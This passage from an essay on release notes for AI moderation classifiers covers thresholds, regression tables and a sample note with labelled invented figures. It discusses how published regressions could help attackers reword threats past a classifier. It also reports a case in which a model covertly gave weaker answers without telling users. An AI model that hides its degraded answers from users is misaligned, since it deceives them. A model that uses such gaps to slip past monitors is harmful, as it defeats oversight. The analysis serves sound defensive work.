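"What changed" should cover everything that can alter a verdict, including the prompt template, the default threshold and, for a probe, the backbone. OpenAI's *Changelog* already lists changes to its developer services by date, and its *Deployment safety* page has dated addenda for models updated since their original system cards. A provider could publish classifier notes in either format.

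To make the table of equivalent thresholds, the provider takes several old thresholds and finds, for each one, the new threshold that gives the same false-positive rate on harmless items. A deployer does the same when re-setting a single threshold. The table should also show recall at both thresholds in each pair, since recall can change even when the false-positive rate stays the same.

Rates for small groups can mislead. Debray and colleagues cite a recommendation to test clinical models on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and add that larger samples can still give imprecise results. They also cite a review of COVID-19 models in which 79% of the published validation studies had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. A release note could adopt the same minimum of 100 and print counts without percentages for any group with fewer harmful items than that. It could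 mark any group with no harmful items "not tested", because readers might take a blank to mean that nothing had changed.

An urgent fix can't wait for a note covering all nine items. On the day of release, the provider can state what it changed, how many harmless test items the fix blocked and when the fix expires. The full note would follow by the expiry date.

### A sample note

The note below takes the size of the test set, the 80% recall and 2% false-positive rate of both versions, and the total numbers of flips from the 10,000-item example in the section on comparing versions. All other figures, dates and details are invented for illustration.

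| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Version 5 replaces version 4 |
| What changed | Retrained on six months of newly labelled posts; same categories and same default threshold (0.50) |
| Test set | 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless items; annotators relabelled every flip without seeing which version flagged it |
| At the old threshold of 0.50 | Recall rises from 80% to 86%; false-positive rate rises from 2.0% to 3.8% |
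| Noise floor | Version 4 retrained with a new seed newly missed 60 harmful items, including 10 threats, and newly blocked 75 harmless ones |
| Known regressions | Threats phrased as jokes; Hindi written in Latin letters |
| Policy changes | None |
| Not tested | Images; languages other than English, Spanish and Hindi |
| Dates | Both versions available from March 1; version 4 closes on September 1 |
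| Testing | Both versions accept the same requests; version 5 is free to run silently until version 4 closes |

Equivalent thresholds (only the 2.0% and the 80% figures come from the example):

| Version 4 threshold | Version 5 threshold | False-positive rate of both | Recall, version 4 | Recall, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 5.0% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 2.0% | 80% | 80% |
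| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.5% | 62% | 58% |

Flips with version 4 at 0.50 and version 5 at 0.62 (only the bottom row comes from the example):

| Group | Newly missed, of harm caught before | Newly caught harm | Newly blocked harmless | Newly passed harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 36 of 200 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Hate speech | 22 of 250 | 30 | 48 | 40 |
| Self-harm | 12 of 150 | 18 | 34 | 20 |
| Sexual content | 20 of 200 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
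| English | 57 of 600 | 72 | 70 | 96 |
| Spanish | 18 of 150 | 12 | 30 | 16 |
| Hindi | 15 of 50 | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| All items | 90 of 800 | 90 | 120 | 120 |

Harmless items are counted under the category for which a version flagged them.

The forum from the previous section could use this note before running any tests of its own. If it switched to version 5 and left its threshold at 0.50, it would wrongly block about 3,800 of its 100,000 harmless posts a day instead of 2,000. Moving the threshold to 0.62 would avoid the increase.

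Threats are a bigger problem. Version 5 misses 18% of the threats that version 4 caught, and the forum's limit is 1%. Retraining alone lost only 5%, so the new training data is a likely cause. McNemar's statistic for threats is 24²/48, or 12.0, which is well above the usual threshold of 3.84 and above the 6.24 that a Bonferroni correction for four categories would require. The forum could keep version 4 for threats until September and adopt version 5 for everything else, while it asks the provider for a fix.

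The Hindi row has too few items for a precise rate. With 15 of 50 lost, the true loss rate could be from about 19% to 44%. Even a 19% loss is serious enough that a deployer with many Hindi-speaking users should collect its own Hindi examples before switching.

The other table shows the problem for a deployer that uses a strict threshold of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would keep its wrongful blocks the same, but it would catch 58% of harm instead of 62%. The headline comparison doesn't show this drop because it uses a threshold of 0.50, where both versions have 80% recall.

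### Whether the details would help attackers

The most serious objection to a detailed release note is that it can help attackers. An entry such as "Hindi written in Latin letters" under known regressions helps deployers decide what to test, but attackers can also use it to write threats that the classifier is more likely to miss.

Anthropic used a related argument in June 2026 to explain why it had hidden some safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company at first made the model give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it made the safeguards visible after protests. It explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take longer to build, while hidden ones could be narrower,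 with very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic nevertheless called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff", and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

Hiding individual blocks is a much bigger step than withholding test results, so we can't tell from this case how much a release note should contain. The case does suggest that openness can have a downside for ordinary users, if a safeguard that people can study has to block a wider range of requests.

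How much a note helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can already find out. Anyone can send text to a free moderation service and reword it until it passes. For such a service, publishing a table of thresholds or a recall figure for all hate speech gives an attacker little help, but describing the exact wording that gets through saves them work. Users never see the verdicts of some monitors, so an attacker could use even the rate for one category to decide where to concentrate. The objection that notes help attackers holds for those monitors, and for subjects such as biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic.

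Private disclosure deals with part of the problem. A provider could publish the changes, the dates, the thresholds and the flips for broad categories, but send the narrow regressions and example texts only to verified deployers until it has fixed the regressions, and then publish those too. OpenAI has already sent retirement notices to developers by email, as a post titled *Deprecation notice* on its forum shows, and it gives its child-abuse classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them. For the most dangerous subjects, the provider could share the figures on newly missed harm only with government testers or outside auditors, much as Anthropic has promised to do with its new safeguards.

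Confidential notes can leak, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If a provider accepts anyone with a payment card as a customer, an attacker can sign up too, so the provider has to verify more than whether a recipient has an account. It should also assume that attackers will eventually learn anything it sends to thousands of companies.

### Embarrassment, local traffic and cost

Providers also have a self-interested reason to stay silent. Rodriguez and colleagues name the fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to disclosure. A provider that publishes a figure like 61.3% looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's classifier is no better. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which the difficulty of testing and the laws on handling abuse images also discourage companies from going first.

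In OpenAI's case, Rodriguez and colleagues criticised the gap but praised the company for revealing it. One favourable response won't reassure a company's lawyers, and this objection will probably hold until large customers ask every provider for the same table. A deployer can help by putting the nine items in its contract, so that leaving a row empty counts against the provider.

A second objection is that a provider can't know how each deployer uses its classifier. This is true, and OpenAI's early partners illustrate it, because none of their results predicts what another company would see. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that rate depends on the company's own rules for banning users. SafetyKit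 found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is its recall for one kind of image.

The provider's note therefore can't replace a deployer's own test, but it can make that test smaller. A deployer that reads the sample note would spend its labelling budget on threats and Hindi text, and would try 0.62 as its first threshold. The ninth item, access to both versions, matters most to deployers whose traffic is unlike the provider's test set.

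Testing also costs money, but much of the work is already part of a normal release. A provider that reports recall already has a labelled test set, and running the old version on it takes little computation. The main extra task in the example is relabelling the 420 flips, which takes about seven hours. If 1,000 deployers each did this themselves, it would take about 7,000 hours in total.

Two items can be expensive. Measuring the noise floor requires retraining the old version, which is cheap for a probe but expensive for a large language model. A breakdown by every category in every language needs many thousands of harmful examples, and the law restricts who may hold child abuse images. OpenAI could train and test its classifier on such material only through a partnership with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of it. A small provider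 can't be expected to fill every row, but it can report the categories it was able to test and mark the others "not tested".

### Notes that nobody reads

A company that uses 20 AI services, each with a monthly update, receives 240 release notes a year. Reading them at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours, which is more time than many companies will spend.

A routine update to a moderation model won't attract the scrutiny that Fable 5 did. Researchers were protesting about Fable 5's hidden limits within hours of its release, even though the system card described them in only one of its 319 pages' many paragraphs. Fable 5 was one of the most closely watched models of the year, and the limits affected the work of the people who objected.

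General warnings don't help much even when people read them. OpenAI's warning that custom thresholds may need recalibration is correct, but it doesn't give a new threshold.

A provider can start the note with the items that require action: the new threshold, any renamed categories and the date the old version shuts down. It can also publish the tables as a data file. A deployer's release software could then compare the flips with the deployer's limits and automatically stop the switch if the new version misses 36 of 200 threats, as in the example. Someone would need to read the full note only if the software found a problem or a row marked "not tested".
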